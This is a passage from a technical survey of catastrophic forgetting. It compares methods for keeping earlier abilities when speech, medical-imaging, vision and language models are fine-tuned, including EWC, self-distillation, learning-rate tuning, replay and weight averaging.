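| Equal penalty on all weights | 10.2 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| EWC | 9.3 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| Output matching | 8.8 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Output matching and EWC | 8.5 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| Both datasets together | 8.4 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 9.9 |

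Output matching beat EWC clearly on two accents and barely on the third. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that EWC weakens as training proceeds because it uses importance values from the original network even after the weights have moved. Combining the methods gave the lowest average for every accent, within 0.7 points of the average from training on both datasets.

They chose the strength of each penalty by testing it on both domains, which requires data from the old one. The system also used one language model, which estimates how plausible a sequence of words is, for the American recordings and another for the other accents. The complete system therefore needed to be given each recording's domain, even though the acoustic network did not.

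### Mammograms from a new hospital

Forgetting has legal as well as technical consequences in medicine. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion*, point out that a model fine-tuned after a regulator has approved it may no longer meet the required standard on its original test. Their model sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. They measured its agreement with radiologists by *kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

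The old data came from 33 institutions and the new data from one hospital. *The unreasonable effectiveness of Batch-Norm statistics in addressing catastrophic forgetting* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the original model scored 0.67 on the old data and 0.56 on the new. Plain fine-tuning cut the score on the old data to 0.16, and adding EWC didn't solve the problem.

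The cause was batch normalization, which rescales features using a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ. During fine-tuning, a program updates the stored mean after every batch:

μ ← 0.9μ + 0.1μ_batch

After 44 batches, the old value contributes less than 1%, and one pass through the new hospital's training images takes about 190 batches. EWC can't prevent this change because it only penalizes changes to weights trained with gradients, which don't include μ and σ.

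Gupta and colleagues therefore kept the old μ and σ both during fine-tuning and when using the model. TENT instead recalculates them from new images, which suits a model that has to work only in the new domain. The table shows kappa for the new hospital and for a second experiment, in which the old and new data came from different types of scanner. All rows except the first use the old μ and σ with EWC.

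| Training | Old institutions | New hospital | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both datasets together | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Normalization layers only | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All layers, best penalty | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| All layers, very strong penalty | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

For the new hospital, the best penalty closed just over half of the gap to training on both datasets, with almost no forgetting. With the combined method, the score on the old scanner fell from 0.67 to 0.60, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that this method completely prevents forgetting. The best λ was 1 for the hospital and 0.005 for the scanner, so a value that works for one change may be far from the best value for another.

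The paper attributes the poor result with a very strong penalty to the model's inability to learn the new domain. That doesn't explain why the penalized model scored 0.23 at the new hospital when the original model scored 0.56 there without further training.

### Expansion without new labels

Unsupervised adaptation can also cause forgetting. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Expansion for Visual Categorization*, measured how several adapted models performed on their source domain, which earlier papers had mostly left out. They then proposed *knowledge distillation domain expansion* (KDDE), which has two stages:

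1. The developer trains one teacher on labelled source images. A second teacher adapts to the target with an existing method, such as CDAN, which aligns features between domains.
2. A new student network learns to reproduce the first teacher's probabilities on source images and the second teacher's on target images.

The student minimises:

L = KL(source teacher ‖ student) on source images + KL(adapted teacher ‖ student) on target images

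The *KL divergence* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they match. KDDE needs the source images throughout training, so it doesn't meet Jung and colleagues' condition about old data, but the trained student works without a domain label.

Wang and colleagues tested it on Office-Home and on DomainNet, a larger dataset with 345 kinds of object. DDC is an older method that matches the average features of the two domains.

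| Method | Office-Home, source | Office-Home, target | DomainNet, source | DomainNet, target | DomainNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 82.6% | 57.5% | 74.6% | 41.5% | 58.0% |
| CDAN | 80.5% | 61.9% | 69.7% | 45.2% | 57.5% |
| KDDE with CDAN | 81.4% | 63.9% | 73.0% | 47.7% | 60.3% |
| DDC | 82.2% | 60.6% | 72.4% | 46.2% | 59.3% |
| KDDE with DDC | 82.6% | 61.6% | 73.8% | 48.0% | 60.9% |

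On DomainNet, CDAN lost more accuracy on the source domain than it gained on the target, so a developer who expects equal numbers of images from each would do better without it. KDDE recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The student also beat its adapted teacher on the target. Wang and colleagues think this is because the student combines the source teacher's low source error with the adapted teacher's aligned features. But they trained the student with a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the gain. A student trained to imitate the adapted teacher alone would be a useful control.

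KDDE also did better than switching between the teachers. On one Office-Home shift, KDDE averaged 68.0%, compared with 66.3% when a classifier chose the teacher for each image and 66.1% when the image's true domain determined the choice. Tuning DDC's alignment weight achieved part of the benefit with fewer resources, raising DDC's average over three shifts from 71.8% to 72.3%, compared with 73.0% for KDDE.

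Wang and colleagues also tested KDDE on eye scans from two brands of machine. On the new machine, accuracy was 61.9% without adaptation, 75.3% with CDAN and 79.8% with KDDE. On the old machine, KDDE scored 85.1%, close to the original model's 85.3%. Compared with no adaptation, KDDE cut false alarms on the new machine from 334 to 148 out of 429 normal scans, but missed cases rose from 9 to 34 out of 471 abnormal scans. For a screening program, the extra missed cases could matter more than the higher accuracy.

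*Unsupervised Domain Expansion from Multiple Sources* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adapts several models, each trained on a different source domain, without access to the old data or labels for the new data. For each new image, the method brings the models' predictions closer together while keeping each model near its own original predictions. Models that are less certain about the new images change more. The final system averages the models' outputs, so it must run one network per source domain.

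In 11 of 12 cases, the better of two ways of combining the networks beat the original models on average over all domains. But the average can rise despite a large loss in one domain. When the new domain was paintings, the updated models raised average accuracy over all four domains from 88.4% to 89.1% and accuracy on paintings from 79.8% to 86.5%, while accuracy on sketches, one of the old domains, fell from 94.8% to 86.3%.

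### Longer sequences and recent tests

Small losses can add up when a model learns several domains in turn. Jung and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into ten groups of images and trained a network on one group after another. Plain fine-tuning ended at 67.2% accuracy and less-forgetful learning at 71.1%, compared with 78.2% for training on all ten groups at once. Less-forgetful learning therefore closed only about a third of the gap. The survey *Accented Speech Recognition* (2021) describes a study by Houston in which EWC closed 65% of the gap between fine-tuning and pooled training over several accents.

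These methods are still in use. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) presents EWC as a way to continue training such a model. *Continual Speech Learning with Fused Speech Features* (2025) uses learning without forgetting as a baseline for Whisper, a large speech model. The paper measures forgetting on each task as the best earlier score minus the current one, so losing any earlier improvement also counts as forgetting.

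Another option is to train fewer weights. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) trains speech models on one Pacific language after another, then tests them on the earlier languages and on English. It compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Small updates concentrated in the part of the model that processes sound reduced forgetting, and the models remained competitive on the new languages.

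Forgetting is most severe when the new data contain only new classes. *AccentCL* (2026) added a sixth accent to a classifier that recognised five. Training on the new accent alone left the classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.3% on the old accents, compared with 77.7% after retraining on all the data. A network can minimise its loss on such data by giving every recording the new label. Domain expansion avoids this extreme because the new domain usually contains all the old classes. *AccentCL* nearly matched full retraining by replaying a limited number of old recordings, which Jung and colleagues' definition rules out.

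## Keeping earlier abilities when language models are fine-tuned

A company that fine-tunes a language model to answer chemistry questions usually wants it to keep writing code, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. This resembles domain expansion, since the original training data are rarely available and one model has to handle both the old and new tasks. But a language model has far more abilities to preserve than an image classifier, too many to test them all. Researchers usually average the scores on a few standard tests and treat a drop in that average as forgetting.

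### Two kinds of fine-tuning and a measure of change

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. Training uses the same next-token prediction loss as pretraining, but computed only on the answer's tokens, with the question given as context.

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO instead reward good answers written by the current version of the model, which is called *on-policy* training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is *off-policy* because it uses answers from another source.

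Questions often have several right answers, so two models can be equally accurate while differing in how far they have moved from the original. The KL divergence measures this distance. If p is the original model's probability for each answer and q is the new model's, then:

KL(original ‖ new) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Suppose a model has to name the gas that plants absorb. It gives a wrong answer half the time, "carbon dioxide" 40% of the time and "CO₂" 10% of the time. The table shows three ways to raise its accuracy to 99%.

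| Training | Wrong answer | "Carbon dioxide" | "CO₂" | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning (idealised) | 1% | 79.2% | 19.8% | 1.61 |
| Supervised, examples say "carbon dioxide" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1.83 |
| Supervised, examples say "CO₂" | 1% | 1% | 98% | 3.20 |

The reward doesn't depend on the wording, so idealised reinforcement learning keeps the two right answers in their original ratio of 4 to 1. No other model with 99% accuracy has a lower divergence. Supervised training moves the model towards the examples' wording, which the model may rarely have used before.

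In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved a general version of this result. When every reward is 0 or 1, an idealised form of reinforcement learning reaches the fully correct model closest to the original. Their proof uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(new ‖ original), and assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, so real training may only get close to that model.

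### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right software command for a request). They also trained a robot model to pick up a can in a simulator. They measured forgetting in the language model with six standard tests, including general knowledge, coding and instruction following, and in the robot model with tasks that involved opening and closing drawers.

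They trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and lengths of training, because comparing the methods at a single setting could have been misleading. For each method, they fitted a curve through the best combinations of new and earlier abilities. Under reinforcement learning, earlier abilities barely changed as the new one improved, but they declined under supervised training. The decline was sharpest when models learned mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses in earlier abilities.

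To find out what predicts forgetting, the team needed many more training runs than is practical with large models, so they used a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the digit task had many equally good solutions. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

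The divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in this loss (R² = 0.96). The same curve fitted both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Changes in the features reached an R² of at most 0.55, and changes in the weights reached 0.58, even when weighted by importance as in elastic weight consolidation. For the language models, the divergence had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

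If divergence determines forgetting, supervised training should also cause little forgetting when its labels are close to what the network already predicts. To test this, the team calculated, for each digit, the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's predictions, and drew training labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that supervised training causes forgetting because of the answers it uses, and that developers could reduce forgetting by choosing different ones.

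### Whether the model's own answers are the key

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and some methods, such as GRPO, also make wrong answers less likely. To separate these two differences, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) compares four methods on the chemistry questions, one for each combination of using the model's own answers or not and learning from wrong answers or not. The two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

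Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics, refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. When the larger Llama model was trained on general knowledge, supervised training raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on the other tests by an average of 38.5. GRPO raised the general knowledge score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests. Removing GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases.

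Chen and colleagues use bell curves to explain why reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised training. Supervised training minimises KL(target ‖ model), which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to any example answer. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which lets the model concentrate on some of the good answers. When they represented the model as a single bell curve, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training, because the whole curve had to move. When they used two curves, one for old abilities and one nearer the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second and left the first largely intact. Even with two curves, it began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from both.

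Fully on-policy training is slow because the model has to write new answers at every step. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on the model's own correct answers caused little or no forgetting if the model wrote a fresh set at the start of each pass through the questions, but that a single set from the original model was not enough.

When the smallest Llama model was trained on correct answers that the original model had generated to general-knowledge questions, it lost 34.6 points on other tests. Its divergence from the original was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. The source of the answers alone makes this hard to explain, because by the reasoning in *RL's Razor*, the original model's own correct answers are the closest to it of any correct answers available. The training process must therefore have moved the model much further than was necessary to fit the data.

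Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. Across their smaller models, the correlation was 0.52 (a linear R² of 0.27). One model had a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO training on arithmetic and showed no forgetting, while another had a divergence of 3.0 after supervised training on general knowledge and lost 14 points. Divergence may still help a developer compare training runs on one task, but no fixed value is safe for every task and model.

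### On-policy training from example answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and often a developer has only examples. *Self-distillation fine-tuning*, from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turns examples into on-policy training. It uses two copies of one model, a student and a teacher:

1. The student reads a question and writes its own answer.
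2. The teacher reads the same question with an example answer in its prompt.
3. For each token of the student's answer, the program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The loss is the sum of KL(teacher ‖ student) over the tokens that the student generated. The method relies on in-context learning to make the teacher better than the student. On tool use, the original model solved 42% of the problems without an example in the prompt and all of them with one. The prompted model also diverged less from the original than a model with supervised fine-tuning did (0.68 compared with 1.26).

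Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Earlier" is the average score on six tests of earlier abilities. In the third row, supervised training is followed by a second stage in which the fine-tuned model learns from the original model on general prompts.

| Training | Science | Earlier | Tool use | Earlier | Medicine | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
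| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Supervised, then repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

With self-distillation, the model learned more and forgot less on all three tasks. It also learned facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It gave fully correct answers to 89% of questions about them, compared with 80% after supervised training on questions and answers and 9% after continued pretraining on the articles.

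Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and it needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, but about 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", although they were given no text to refer to.

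### Choosing settings for retention as well as gain

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that such comparisons make supervised training look worse than it is. In the self-distillation experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings only by its performance on the new task. This can lead to settings that cause the model to lose many earlier abilities for a tiny gain on the new task.

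Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment with two supervised settings. A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with 64 examples per batch gave 67.4% on tool use and 54.3% on earlier abilities. A rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with 16 examples per batch gave 66.3% and 63.5%. With the second setting, the model answered one fewer of the 97 tool-use questions correctly but scored 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. Self-distillation gave 67.4% on tool use and 64.4% on earlier abilities.

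They then compared the methods after *retention-aware tuning*, choosing the settings with the highest value of:

gain on the new task − average loss on earlier abilities

This comparison covered nine earlier abilities, including refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks. The third new task was multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss |
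|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised training and self-distillation are about equal on science and tool use, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. If a developer could accept a loss of at most 3 points in earlier abilities, supervised training would raise the bar exam score by only 7.3 points and self-distillation by 18.5. Self-distillation also worked well over a wider range of learning rates, but it could still cause a great deal of forgetting if the developer ignored retention. For tool use, Joshi and colleagues chose the settings and reported the results on the same 97 questions, which makes those scores somewhat optimistic for both methods.

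The averages also hide large changes in single abilities. After supervised training on science, the score for following instructions fell by 9 points while the coding score rose by 6. Training on the bar exam lowered the refusal test score from 77.2% to 65.2% with supervised training and to 70.9% with self-distillation. On science, supervised training did better (75.1% compared with 73.0%). A developer who cares about refusals should therefore set a separate limit for them instead of relying on an average.

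Joshi and colleagues also repeated four experiments from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on five other tests.

| Llama model and new task | Supervised, comparison settings | Supervised, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| 8 billion, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
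| 1 billion, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| 1 billion, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Gentler settings for supervised training removed most of the forgetting in every case. With those settings, supervised training matched GRPO in the first row, but GRPO learned more in the second and third rows and forgot less in the fourth. The comparison gives supervised training an advantage, because Joshi and colleagues adjusted its settings but used a single setting for GRPO in each row.

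Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting, but the model performed worse on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Batch size may explain the difference. With 16 examples per batch instead of 128, the model makes eight times as many updates in each pass, so it can learn more at a low rate.

These results show that supervised training on other people's answers doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. On-policy training still caused less forgetting on the bar exam and with the smallest Llama model. The choice of settings can't explain the whole disagreement, because *RL's Razor* compared full trade-off curves over a range that included the learning rates and batch sizes that worked for Joshi and colleagues. It still found substantial forgetting on the same science questions with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues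 report that they had difficulty reproducing the amount of forgetting in the self-distillation paper and don't know why.

A developer with example answers can sensibly start with well-tuned supervised training, which is simpler and cheaper than self-distillation. Self-distillation is worth trying if training on the new task still weakens earlier abilities. Either way, the developer has to test those abilities during tuning, which takes a lot of computation. Joshi and colleagues found two ways to reduce this. Testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusals led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine abilities. A search that lowered the learning rate whenever the loss in earlier abilities exceeded 2 points needed four supervised training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for science and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best combined score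 on the bar exam.

They also looked for warning signs that don't require testing earlier abilities, but neither the size of the weight changes nor the loss on the new task distinguished the harmful runs from the others. They do not report trying KL divergence, which *RL's Razor* recommends for this purpose.

### Why a lower learning rate preserves more

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on conversations. Models trained with lower learning rates kept more of their earlier abilities, and their features changed less. They compared models at equal training loss to rule out the possibility that a low rate preserves abilities simply because the model learns less.

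Their explanation is that doubling the size of a training step roughly doubles the change in the features but less than doubles the reduction in the loss, because the loss curve flattens near the bottom. Suppose a step of size s changes the features by s and lowers the loss by s − ½s². A step of 0.1 then changes the features by 1.05 for each unit of loss removed, while a step of 1 changes them by 2. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss while changing the features about half as much.

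Forgetting also depends on how sharply the loss curve bends. If it bends one and a half times as sharply, a step of 1 lowers the loss by only 0.25 and changes the features by 4 per unit of loss reduction. Rofin and colleagues found that the curve bends more sharply when the learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining. Checkpoints of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, began to forget much more in fine-tuning at exactly the stage of pretraining where the learning rate started to fall. This gives developers another reason to want checkpoints from before the final decay, as Kotha and Liang requested.

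It may also explain *catastrophic overtraining*, the finding by Springer and colleagues in 2025 that longer pretraining can make a model forget more when fine-tuned. *Forgetting in Language Models* instead attributes this to a lack of capacity, since a small model trained on a great deal of text has no room left for new information. Its experiments compared 6-million-parameter models pretrained on different amounts of English and Spanish text. Those with the most pretraining couldn't learn more Spanish without losing English, even with a strong penalty for forgetting. Both causes could operate at once, since one concerns how training moves the weights and the other how much they can store.

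Rofin and colleagues advise using the lowest learning rate that doesn't reduce performance on the new task. They measured the new task's loss only on the training examples, so they can't say how much a given rate would reduce performance on new ones. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, a third pass through the science questions at a low rate did not fully match the gains from two passes at a higher rate.

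### Replaying text that the original model writes

Methods such as learning without forgetting compare the old and new networks on inputs from the new domain, which may reveal little about the old one. A language model makes a better check possible, because it can generate text similar to its original training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* uses such text in a penalty:

L = L_new + λ · KL(original ‖ new), with the divergence measured on text that the original model wrote

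In *self-generated replay*, a frozen copy of the model generates passages before fine-tuning, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. During fine-tuning, the new model is trained to match the original's predictions on those passages.

Models trained as chat assistants pose a problem because they normally write only in reply to a user, and nobody has a representative set of users' questions. The paper's solution was to give the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 only the marker that opens a document. The model wrote passages resembling pretraining text, such as a medical abstract, a fairy-tale commentary and a computer program.

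The researchers used these passages while training the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, and it worked equally well with another organisation's pretraining text. But training the model to predict that text directly, without using the original model's probabilities, caused more forgetting than no replay. Ordinary prediction of unfamiliar text trains the model on a new distribution, while the penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions.

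Replay also reduces the need for a low learning rate, because with replay the model could learn at a high rate and still forget little. Without replay, cutting the rate to a tenth required about ten times as many steps to reach the same loss. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million parameters, and the Verilog test did not measure refusals or other safety behaviour. Replaying passages that resemble web pages may do little to preserve how a model responds to harmful requests.

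### Low-rank updates and averaged weights

Another approach limits how the weights can change. In LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, the matrix added to each fixed weight matrix W is the product of two thin ones:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a *rank* of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many as W. The update can then change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions.

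In 2024, Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using Llama 2 models. LoRA usually learned less of the new domain and forgot less of the old ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that LoRA learned less but forgot more when a 205-million-parameter model was trained on mathematical text. That test may understate LoRA's performance, because it used the same low learning rate for every method and LoRA often needs a higher one. Still, training only a small number of weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

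*Weight averaging* needs no change to training at all. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual, then mixes the old and new weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

The two-weight example used for elastic weight consolidation shows why averaging can help. Plain fine-tuning moved both weights from 0 to 0.5, which cut the new loss from 0.50 to 0 and raised the old loss by 1.26. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning sets both to 0.25, where the new loss is 0.125 and the old loss has risen by only 0.32. The averaged model keeps three-quarters of the improvement with a quarter of the increase in the old loss, because both losses grow with the square of the distance from their lowest points. Real networks have more complicated losses, and the average of two good networks can perform badly if the path between them crosses a region of high loss.

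Wortsman and colleagues introduced this method for pretrained image models in 2021, under the name WiSE-FT. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and averaged its new weights with the original ones. The averaged model was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on ImageNet and 4 to 6 points more accurate on five shifted versions of it. In 2023, Lin and colleagues applied averaging to language models trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and found that it balanced new behaviour and earlier abilities better than the other methods they tried.

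A developer can try many values of α after a single training run, so averaging takes much less compute to tune than a learning rate. The developer still has to test the earlier abilities to choose a value, and an α that preserves general knowledge may not preserve refusals.
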